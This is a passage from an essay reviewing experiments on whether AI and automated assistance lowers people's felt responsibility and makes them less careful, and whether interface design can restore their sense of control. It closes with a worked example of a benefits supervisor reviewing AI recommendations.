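$$R = r_0 + aA + u, \qquad C = c_0 + c'A + bR + v.$$

The total effect of assistance on errors is $c' + ab$, where $ab$ is the part that appears to pass through felt responsibility. For example, if assistance lowers felt responsibility by 20 points ($a = -20$) and each point lost is associated with 0.05 more errors ($b = -0.05$), the indirect effect is one extra error per person.

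The terms $u$ and $v$ stand for everything else that affects responsibility and errors, respectively. The indirect effect is causal only if nothing in $u$ also belongs in $v$. Randomly assigning assistance lets us interpret $a$ as causal, but not $b$, because felt responsibility is not randomly assigned. Conscientious people, for instance, may feel more responsible and also make fewer errors. The analysis would then find an indirect effect even if felt responsibility had no effect on errors. People who rate their responsibility after the task may also base the rating on how they behaved.

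Mediation analysis is still useful for finding which steps from assistance to felt responsibility to worse performance are weakly supported. If assistance clearly doesn't change felt responsibility in some task, the feeling can't explain why people do worse at that task with assistance.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing an AI classifier's answer. The researchers had altered the classifier's inputs so that it was wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the classifier. On average, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one once and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers, so the advice slightly lowered their accuracy.

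Participants then rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the outcomes. The table shows how understanding was related to giving up correct answers:

| Path from understanding to giving up correct answers | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | 0.21 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | 0.664 × 0.327 | 0.22 |
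| Direct | – | −0.26 |
| Total | – | 0.17 |

In a study of 200 people by Matschak and colleagues, those who felt they understood the AI trusted it more and assigned it more responsibility. People who did either also tended to give up more correct answers. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people rely too much on AI. But they randomly assigned only the explanations, and these had no significant correlation with either the responsibility assigned to the AI or the number of correct answers given up (both about 0.10).

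Participants also gave their ratings after the 12 cars, so someone who had followed the AI several times could reasonably have concluded that it was responsible for her answers. That would reverse the proposed cause and effect. A model in which trust and responsibility influenced each other fitted almost as well as the original, so the data are only weak evidence for one order over the other. Since everyone received the AI's advice, the experiment can't show whether advice lowers felt responsibility.

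### Checking the machine's work

Much of the research on careless reliance comes from aviation, where psychologists distinguish omission errors from commission errors. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, and a commission error when they follow the machine's instruction without checking it or despite better evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that counted both. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

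Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.2 among students without it. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. The aid made them less watchful, although they responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84).

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (r = 0.44) and commission (r = 0.66). Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors of both kinds (r = 0.44 and 0.59), and with 39 people we can't tell which belief mattered more. Simple overconfidence in the aid doesn't seem to explain the errors, because on average students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. They may have followed it mainly because it saved effort while they were busy with the joystick.

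A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Diffusion of responsibility could still have made each member of a pair less careful, because having a second person to notice problems could have offset the drop in care.

To test whether feeling less responsible makes people more careless or harmful, researchers have to change how responsible people feel and see whether their behavior changes. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick came close in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), where they varied what people in a flight simulation were accountable for. According to *Check the box!*, people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and made fewer automation errors.

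This experiment is some of the best evidence that making people answerable can make them more careful. However, a student who expects to explain her mistakes to an experimenter may check the gauges only to avoid embarrassment, without feeling more responsible. The experiment also doesn't show that the aid had made people careless by lowering their felt responsibility, because extra accountability could improve anyone's work.

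The effect may be harder to produce among professionals. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots didn't perform significantly differently when experimenters held them accountable, perhaps because pilots already answer for their flying every day. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. That fits the idea that feeling responsible makes people more careful, but careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more out of habit.

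*Check the box!* reports a newer experiment that tried to change felt responsibility more directly. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages.

One group received basic instructions. A second was also warned that similar AI systems make errors. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. The table shows averages, with the last two columns taken from the first task:

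| Instructions | Felt responsibility (1 to 5) | Detailed pages opened | Correct choices out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2.6 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Warning about errors | 2.7 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Reminder of responsibility | 3.5 | 10.5 | 4.2 |

The reminder raised ratings of responsibility but didn't reliably increase checking. The warning increased some kinds of checking without raising those ratings. This is evidence against the idea that people check carelessly mainly because they feel less responsible. Skitka's study of one- and two-person crews found a similar pattern. Crews that learned about the errors people make with automation made fewer commission errors (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8), but telling crews that they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference.

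The evidence against felt responsibility is weaker than the table suggests. Participants rated only one statement, that they had checked the dashboard because data protection law made them feel responsible. People who had just read about that law could agree more strongly without feeling more responsible. The 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect ran from about 4 fewer detailed pages to 8 more, so the reminder could have worked as well as the warning. Choosing applicants was also easy, which left little room for better decisions.

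Reminders can even make people more likely to follow the AI, as in Liu and Wu's experiment with physicians. A reminder that appears only when someone disagrees with the AI may make disagreeing seem risky, whether or not it changes how responsible they feel.

People can also become less attentive without reporting less responsibility. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, looked for social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task in a team than alone. One group searched circuit boards for defects alone, while the other received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working with it found 3.3 of these on average, whereas people working alone found 4.2.

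Both groups searched almost all of each board, took about the same time, and gave similar ratings of their responsibility for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people with the robot looked at the boards with less mental effort. If the ratings are accurate, lower felt responsibility can't explain this. Perhaps people working with the robot had learned that there was rarely anything left to find, and people easily overlook what they seldom see. But a single rating at the end could miss a small or temporary drop in felt responsibility. In Beyer's 2017 game with a rolling ball, for example, players' brains responded less strongly to outcomes when a partner could have acted, and few people would notice such a change in themselves.

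### Keeping the money

A careless person may not realise that she is doing harm. Economists study more deliberate choices with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish player can't claim to have trusted a machine's judgement if she knows exactly what her choice will cost the recipient.

In the version of the game used in *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2019), players either decided alone or shared the decision with another person or a computer. Few chose selfishly when they decided alone, but more did when they shared the decision with a computer. They behaved much the same with a human partner.

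Feeling less responsible when acting with AI looks like the diffusion of responsibility found in human groups. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no difference in felt responsibility between people with a human partner and people with a computer partner, and their 2018 working paper reports no difference in guilt either. An earlier conference version (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017) had reported that the type of partner strongly affected perceived responsibility. In both versions, its effect on choices was small and insignificant, so neither supports the idea that feeling less responsible makes people behave worse.

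People may still have chosen more selfishly with a partner than alone because they felt less responsible. But sharing a decision can also reduce the average harm of a selfish choice. Suppose that the selfish division takes effect only if both partners choose it, and that the computer chooses it half the time. A selfish choice that would cost the recipient $4 when made alone then costs $2 on average, so someone who cares about the recipient as much as before has less reason to avoid it.

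In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman had participants divide $10 between themselves and a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave the recipient significantly less than the others did. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that delegating the transfer made it morally easier to be selfish.

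Because people chose for themselves whether to involve the AI, those who did may have already intended to give less. Suppose 35 out of 100 people have already decided to give $2 and the other 65 to give $4. If only the first group uses ChatGPT, because they prefer not to face the recipient, people who use it will give $2 less on average, even though it changed nobody's decision.

This explanation could still hold even though people who generally care more about others were more likely to involve the AI. The AI's users weren't simply the most selfish participants, but they may already have decided to give less before involving it. A usually generous person who wants to keep the money this time has the most to gain from an excuse.

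Tontrup and Sprigman included a control condition in which an ordinary program replaced ChatGPT and followed the same procedure. Comparing only the people who used each helper would still leave a selection problem, because ChatGPT and the program may appeal to different people. It is safer to compare everyone who had the option of using an AI with everyone in a randomly assigned group without it, including those who declined the AI. If declining it doesn't change what people give, the effect of involving it is

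$$\frac{\bar{G}_{\text{option}} - \bar{G}_{\text{no option}}}{s},$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average amount given and $s$ is the share of people who take up the option. For example, if the averages were $3.30 and $3.65 and 35% involved the AI, it would have lowered their giving by $1. If both averages were $3.30, the AI would have had no effect on average, however little its users gave.

Tontrup and Sprigman also found that people who assigned more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. We would expect this from people trying to shed responsibility, but those who had used the AI also had a motive to describe it as responsible. Even if the option to involve the AI did lower average giving, users might mainly have expected the recipient to blame them less.

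Other evidence suggests that delegation can make people behave worse, whether or not feeling less responsible is the reason. Nils Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheated more when they could delegate a task to an AI.

### Bad choices without any loss of responsibility

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes a drone simulation in which participants made life-and-death choices using random advice from a robot. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 650 ms each, marked as showing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or allies. After hearing the robot's advice, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong and stressed that the decisions were up to them.

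The 135 participants in the first experiment initially answered correctly 72% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%. They also reversed the decision about firing in 62% of these cases. Nobody told them whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn that the advice was worthless.

Misplaced trust can explain this even if participants felt fully responsible for every missile. Let $h$ be the participant's own accuracy and $r$ the accuracy she expects from the robot. There are only two possible answers, so if they disagree, one of them must be right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the robot is

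$$p = \frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h) + (1-r)h}.$$

With $h = 0.72$ and $r = 0.9$, $p$ is 0.78, so a conscientious person who thought the robot was 90% accurate ought to change her answer. The robot was actually guessing, so $r$ was 0.5 and $p$ was only 0.28. She would have made the wrong choice because she overestimated the robot's accuracy, not because she cared less about whom she killed.

Several details support this interpretation. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it. Those who changed their answer were initially less confident in it (an average of 49%, versus 66% for those who kept theirs), and people who doubt their own memory have more reason to take advice. Participants also hadn't stopped thinking for themselves. Their accuracy fell to 54%, but it would have fallen to about 46% if they had changed right and wrong answers equally often.

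However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the simulation, so some may have rated it as intelligent to justify having given way to it. Trust is enough to explain the results, but participants may also have felt less responsible.

### Refusing harmful orders

If feeling less responsible makes people obey, those who still feel responsible under orders should refuse more often. *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, by Le and Caspar, reports an experiment in which 70 people took turns hearing recorded orders to give another participant a real, mildly painful shock (64 trials) or to refrain (32 trials). They could press the shock key or the no-shock key whatever the order, and the researchers neither rewarded obedience nor punished refusal. Participants refused to give a shock 22% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 0 to 69%.

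At the end, participants rated how responsible they had felt from 0 to 100. People who felt more responsible refused more often, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and responsibility accounted for only about 8% of the variation in refusals. A rating 24 points higher was associated with a refusal rate about 6 or 7 percentage points higher. The correlation was no longer significant after correction for the number of correlations tested (p = 0.155). In a model that also included respect for authority and several other factors, responsibility just reached significance (p = 0.048).

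Participants rated their responsibility only once, after all 96 trials, so refusing may have made them feel responsible instead of the other way round. A person who defies an order has clearly made a choice, and in other experiments with shocks, choosing freely greatly increases felt responsibility. Le and Caspar also warn that people who had given many shocks may have lowered their ratings to protect their self-image. They cite an experiment in which people who obeyed orders to kill live bugs still reported high responsibility, so feeling responsible evidently doesn't guarantee that people will refuse.

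Binding results don't answer this question. Binding was stronger when people refused to give a shock than when they obeyed an order to give one. But it was just as strong when they obeyed an order not to give one, so stronger binding seems to be linked more to sparing the victim than to defying the experimenter.

The scanner study by Caspar and colleagues gives another reason for caution, because participants gave no fewer shocks on average when they felt more responsible. The 25 participants in the scanner felt 63% less responsible under orders than when they could choose freely. When free to choose, they gave shocks on about 26 of 48 trials, earning 5 pence for each, though individuals gave anywhere from one shock to 48. Under orders, the experimenter told them to give 24, and they rarely disobeyed.

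This comparison can't rule out an effect of felt responsibility, because the experimenter fixed the number of harmful orders and the money gave people a reason to hurt each other. Caspar and colleagues plausibly suggest that a worker whose manager orders her to neglect safety rules may take greater risks if she feels less agency, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Separating responsibility from trust, effort and blame

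A simple model shows why felt responsibility is so hard to isolate. Suppose a person checks a machine's work whenever the expected benefit of checking is greater than the effort:

$$e\,d\,(\rho H + B) > k.$$

Here $e$ is the chance she gives to the machine being wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would catch the mistake, and $H$ is the harm the mistake would do to others. Her felt responsibility, $\rho$, runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much that harm weighs on her. $B$ is the blame she expects for a mistake, and $k$ is the effort of checking. Suppose that $e$ is 0.05, $d$ is 0.8, $\rho$ is 1, $H$ is 100, $B$ is 50 and $k$ is 5. Any one of four changes is then enough to make her stop checking:

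| Change (invented numbers) | Benefit of checking | Effort | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 5 | Yes |
| She trusts the machine more ($e$ = 0.02) | 2.4 | 5 | No |
| Checking takes more effort ($k$ = 7) | 6.0 | 7 | No |
| She no longer expects blame ($B$ = 0) | 4.0 | 5 | No |
| She feels less responsible ($\rho$ = 0.4) | 3.6 | 5 | No |

An observer who only sees her skip the check can't tell which of these happened. A machine could easily cause all four at once by being accurate, increasing her caseload and giving her something to blame.

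To isolate the effect of felt responsibility, researchers would have to change it while holding everything else constant. Participants could review applications for small grants to real people, who would lose money if they were wrongly refused. Half of the participants would see a program's recommendations, and half would review the same applications without them. Within each half, researchers would tell some participants, chosen at random, that they were responsible for the results, and tell the rest that the team that prepared the files was responsible. Participants' decisions would have the same influence on the results in both cases.

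Participants given the program would first practise with it until they knew it was wrong in 10% of cases. All participants would have the same time and pay, and their answers would be anonymous so that nobody could blame them. The researchers would count how many supporting documents each person opened. Before anyone learned the results, participants would rate how responsible they felt, and those with the program would earn a bonus for accurately estimating its error rate. The test would work only if the instructions changed the ratings of responsibility but not the estimates of the error rate.

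If people using the program are careless because they feel less responsible, they should open fewer documents than people working alone, and the gap should shrink when the instructions keep them feeling responsible. If they check less only because the program saves them effort or because they trust it, the gap should stay the same whoever is responsible. If the program reduces checking by 0.4 standard deviations when the other team is responsible, the study would need about 200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had disappeared entirely, and more if it only narrowed.

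People might also infer from the instructions that the researchers want them to be careful. To test this, another group could use the program after reading a request to be careful, with responsibility still assigned to the team that prepared the files. If this group opened as many documents as the people told that they were responsible, but without feeling any more responsible, the instructions could have worked simply as a request to be careful.

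## Can design restore the sense of control and responsibility?

A hospital can change what its AI program shows a radiologist, when she sees it, and what she has to do before she signs the report. Many designers hope such changes will make people feel in control again and take responsibility for the result. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but often measured only people's feelings or only their performance.

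### Announcing the machine's next move

The simplest remedy is to tell operators what the system is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments on supervising aircraft (*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, 2018). Messages about the system's next action made people accept the system more and perform better. Pagliari and colleagues report that these messages also strengthened people's sense of control.

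A message about the next manoeuvre can help the supervisor by telling her what to expect, so that the event matches a prediction, and by giving her time to object or prepare. Only the extra time gives her more control. But the announcement itself might make her feel more in control, as announcements alone gave Wegner's participants some sense of control over another person's arms. Researchers could test this by sending the message early enough for the supervisor to intervene in some blocks and too late in others. If late messages raised felt control just as much, the feeling wouldn't depend on being able to intervene.

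Pagliari and colleagues propose a broader remedy, in which AI systems explain their immediate and longer-range intentions. A car might announce that it is about to change lanes so that it can leave the motorway. They expect such explanations to strengthen the user's sense of agency and thereby make the system more acceptable. The driving simulation by Le Bars and colleagues supports the link between explanations and agency.

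Two experiments from the same research group tested a less detailed explanation, a number showing how confident the system was. In the first, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), people avoided obstacles with a system that sometimes chose the direction for them. When they could see its confidence, they had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and rated the system more favourably, though they also reported exerting less control over the task.

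The second experiment varied how often the system was right. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, analysed data from 34 people who had to avoid a drifting cloud of dots by pressing the left or right arrow key. They chose the key in half the trials and had to press the one the system selected in the rest. The system showed its confidence in half the trials. A sound followed each press, and participants estimated the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 ms.

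| System's reliability | Binding (average underestimate of the delay) | Correct when choosing freely | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 159 ms | 78.3% | 45 |
| Medium | 146 ms | 79.9% | 55 |
| High | 127 ms | 83.2% | 67 |

Binding was strongest with the system that made the most mistakes. Vantrepotte and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people have to put more effort into a task when they can't rely on the help. But a designer who tried to maximize binding would choose the system that people found least useful and performed worst with.

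Reliability affected binding only when the system showed its confidence (184 ms with the least reliable system, 121 ms with the most reliable). The analysis found no overall effect of showing confidence on binding, although the abstract links the more explicable system to more agency. When the system hid its confidence, binding was stronger if the system chose (156 ms) than if participants did (121 ms). Experiments in which people follow orders usually find the opposite, and it is hard to accept binding here as a measure of felt control.

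Participants chose correctly more often when they saw the system's confidence (82% against 79%). But in trials where they chose freely, they could also tell from the confidence figures which direction the system favoured. The improvement could therefore have come from good advice rather than from explanation. A fairer test would give everyone the same recommendation and vary only whether they saw the confidence.

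Research on other AI advice gives more reason for doubt. Greater acceptance of advice is an improvement only when the system is reliable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports a study of primary care physicians and laypeople in which explanations could do more harm than good in some situations, perhaps because they were too persuasive.

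### Judging first and answering questions

A radiologist who marks a scan before seeing the AI program's result has at least formed a judgement of her own. Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they force people to think before accepting a recommendation. According to *AI Watchdog*, for single decisions, committing to a judgement first reduces mistaken reliance more dependably than explanations do. But when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations.

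In the drone simulation with random advice, participants often deferred to the robot even though they had answered first. Every participant answered first, so the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more otherwise. Liu and Wu's experiment with physicians has the same limitation.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what happens when people have to think before approving something. The researchers gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of them. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions before judging the draft. A second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

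The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and the group that imagined changes accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so neither kind of question reliably beat having none. After adjustment for the tasks and for differences between people, looking for assumptions was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than having no questions. Participants found imagining changes more helpful, so their impressions are a poor guide to what protects them. The researchers measured mental workload and helpfulness, but not agency or felt responsibility.

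Asking people for a reason also makes them answerable for it. Accountability has improved checking in some experiments but not others. Didion and colleagues recommend prompting users to reflect and judge their responsibility deliberately, but they didn't test a prompt.

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) point out that studies of these designs rarely check whether people still feel that the decision is theirs. They designed an experiment in which clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with an argument for it, instead of one recommendation. In a 22-item questionnaire, clinicians report how much the system influenced them, whether the decision was their own and how responsible they feel. But all participants use the ordinary system first, so practice could explain any change. The responsibility items also combine felt responsibility with legal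 liability and readiness to defend the decision to a reviewer, so a clinician could score high without feeling responsible.

A related study, *From Oracular to Judicial* (Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), reports that contrasting explanations made experienced users more accurate and more confident on complex cases, while less experienced users benefited less. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the design may also preserve a sense of agency, but greater confidence in a diagnosis is weak evidence for this, since a doctor can be very sure of an answer because the program gave it to her.

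### Steering the output

Letting people direct the AI while it works should return some of the lost cues, because they can see their choices affect the result. In the largest test, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026), 800 people prepared for an imagined negotiation over food aid. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents before answering written questions. One group had only the documents and a notepad, and another also had a chatbot. A third received a finished AI analysis. The fourth built the same kind of analysis by questioning the AI and accepting or rejecting its changes.

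People with AI covered about 3.7 percentage points more of what experienced negotiators thought a good preparation should include. People who steered the AI covered 3.2 points more than those given a finished analysis, though this could be chance (p = 0.06). They also asked for more kinds of analysis and felt that preparing took less effort.

Participants, however, felt about equally in control of the process in every group, including the group without AI, with average ratings between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7. Their sense of ownership of the preparation was 0.42 standard deviations lower with AI, and steering had no detectable effect on it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of steering, estimated from the group sizes, is −0.29 to 0.13, so steering could have restored only a small part of the loss.

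The ownership score averages three ratings, only one of which measures how responsible people felt for the content. Felt responsibility might therefore have stayed the same while the sense of having done the work fell. The analysis included fewer than half of the people who entered the study, and completion rates differed between groups, which makes small differences harder to trust.

An AI can also ask the user questions before it produces anything. Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, built a tool for making images, stories and videos that shows users its assumptions and lets them correct those assumptions first. Eight colleagues tried it. On a five-point scale where 3 meant no change, they rated its effect on their agency at 4.1 on average and its effect on authorship at 2.8. One participant felt no ownership after spending the whole time choosing between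 options the tool offered. The study had no control group, and participants compared the tool with their usual ones from memory.

A more direct comparison found the opposite. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people who replied to emails by answering an AI's questions felt less agency and control than when they wrote a prompt or worked without AI. The differences were large, although the statistics suggest the study had only about 12 participants. In that study, the AI's questions replaced the user's own prompt, whereas Wang and Pushkarna's tool started from a prompt the user wrote. People's sense of control may depend more on who sets the agenda than on how many choices they get. Similarly, some writers in *From Use to Oversight* felt in control because the assistant made suggestions only when they asked.

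Using a person's own material isn't enough to restore their sense of ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose AI drew on passages they had highlighted relied on it more, edited less and felt less ownership (3.7 against 4.8) than people with an ordinary assistant.

Having people write a draft before they turn to AI looks more promising. Penn State reports an experiment in which copying AI-generated answers reduced felt ownership by nearly 20%. Ma and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI this passively felt less ownership than those who wrote a draft and then asked the AI to refine it. Ownership could also affect what people do. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) reports that people felt less committed to goals that a language model had written for them, and that those who felt more ownership of their goals were more likely to start acting on them. But people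 who already wanted to pursue a goal would probably have felt more ownership and acted sooner anyway.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Researchers disagree about what these designs should achieve. Pagliari and colleagues want operators to feel in control, even if that feeling is an illusion. They acknowledge that this raises ethical questions, but weigh them against the benefit of keeping operators engaged, since disengaged operators are slow to notice errors and struggle to take over in an emergency. Vantrepotte and colleagues likewise suggest using the experience of control to guide the design of systems that people will accept.

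Hattab (2026), in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the main task is to preserve people's causal control rather than win their trust. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that someone who makes the final choice about using an AI's output doesn't necessarily control the action the AI carries out. An interface that makes users feel in control without giving them control could also help turn them into moral crumple zones, because they would be less likely to complain that they lack the time or authority to change the results.

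The engagement argument is strongest where paying attention lets people actually intervene later. A pilot who feels involved during a quiet flight may take over faster when the autopilot fails, so that feeling could save lives even if it is partly illusory. The argument fails where the operator can't intervene however alert she is. Feeling too little control is also a risk, because a doctor with a working veto who feels powerless may never use it.

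Some designs address responsibility directly. *The Endless Tuning* (2025) presents a protocol meant to keep AI from replacing people and to fill the responsibility gap. Its developers tested it with one expert each in loan decisions, pneumonia diagnosis and art style recognition, and focused on the experts' experience rather than their accuracy. However, if the gap exists because nobody has enough control, making an expert feel responsible doesn't fill it.

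A gain in felt control is more than cosmetic if the design meets four conditions:

1. The person's input can change the result, and she has the time and information to use it.
2. She intervenes more often when the machine is wrong, by enough to improve the results.
3. Her feeling of control falls when her actual control does.
4. Others hold her accountable only for mistakes she had a fair chance of catching.

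The third condition is that people learn what their choices did. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025) similarly argues that the controls on recommendation systems support agency when users can both act and see that their actions matter.

### One approval screen, built three ways

The supervisor in the benefits office reviews 400 claims a day, with 72 seconds for each. Over ten days she reviews 4,000 recommendations, and if the system errs on 1% of them, 40 are wrong. Her screen shows the recommendation, a link to the file, and buttons to approve or reverse. Suppose she reverses 40 recommendations, but only four of those were wrong.

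Let $N$ be the number of recommendations she reviews and $M$ the number of mistakes among them. If she reverses a proportion $c$ of the mistakes and a proportion $f$ of the correct recommendations, the number of mistakes left is

$$M_{\text{after}} = M - cM + f(N-M).$$

Here that is 40 − 4 + 36 = 72, so her review makes the results worse than the system's own 40 mistakes. She improves them only if

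$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{N-M}{M},$$

which is 99 for these claims. Because mistakes are so rare, she would have to be 99 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one. She is only about 11 times as likely.

Suppose the office responds by adding reassuring features to her screen: a sentence explaining each recommendation, a banner stating that the decision is hers, and a box to tick once she has reviewed the file. She feels more in control, but she has no more time than before and reverses the same claims as before.

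Alternatively, the office could send her only the 400 claims about which the system is least certain, giving her more than ten minutes for each. She would read the file and enter her own decision before seeing the recommendation. She could also correct a wrong income figure and watch the recommendation change, and she would later learn how appeals turned out. The other 3,600 claims would go out under the names of the managers who chose this arrangement.

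| Ten days, invented numbers | Current screen | Reassuring screen | Rebuilt process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims she reviews | 4,000 | 4,000 | 400 |
| System's mistakes among them | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Mistakes she reverses | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Correct recommendations she reverses | 36 | 36 | 4 |
| Mistakes left among all 4,000 claims | 72 | 72 | 20 |
| Felt control (1 to 7) | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The two new designs would score equally on a survey of felt control. The reassuring screen fails the first condition in practice, because the supervisor can press "reverse" but can't read enough of the file to know when she should. It also fails the second, since her decisions still do more harm than good. Requiring a written reason for every decision wouldn't fix this. If each reason took 20 seconds, she would have only 52 seconds left for the file. Requiring a reason only for reversals would make approval easier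 than reversal, whatever the file contained.

The rebuilt process meets the second condition mainly because she reviews the claims the system is uncertain about. Those 400 claims contain 30 mistakes, so she needs to be only about 12 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one, and she is about 74 times as likely. If the system's uncertainty did not predict its mistakes, her 400 claims would contain only about four. Working just as carefully, she would then catch about three mistakes and introduce about four, leaving 41 in all. The office therefore has to test how the system sorts claims as well as the screen she uses.

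To test the third condition, the office could have supervisors work through old claims in a simulation that shows them the final decisions. In some sessions their reversals would take effect, and in others the system would override them. If supervisors felt equally in control in both, the screen would be giving them a sense of control that doesn't depend on their actual power. The researchers should also ask supervisors, on anonymous forms, how responsible they feel, since a sense of duty might keep that rating high.

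The last condition depends on the office's rules more than on the screen. Of the 20 mistakes left by the rebuilt process, ten never reached the supervisor, and the managers should be held responsible for those. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for the six she missed and the four she introduced, as long as she really had ten minutes for each claim. If the office raised her quota to 400 claims a day and kept the same screen, she would again have only 72 seconds for each, and it would be unfair to hold her to the same standard even if she still felt in control.
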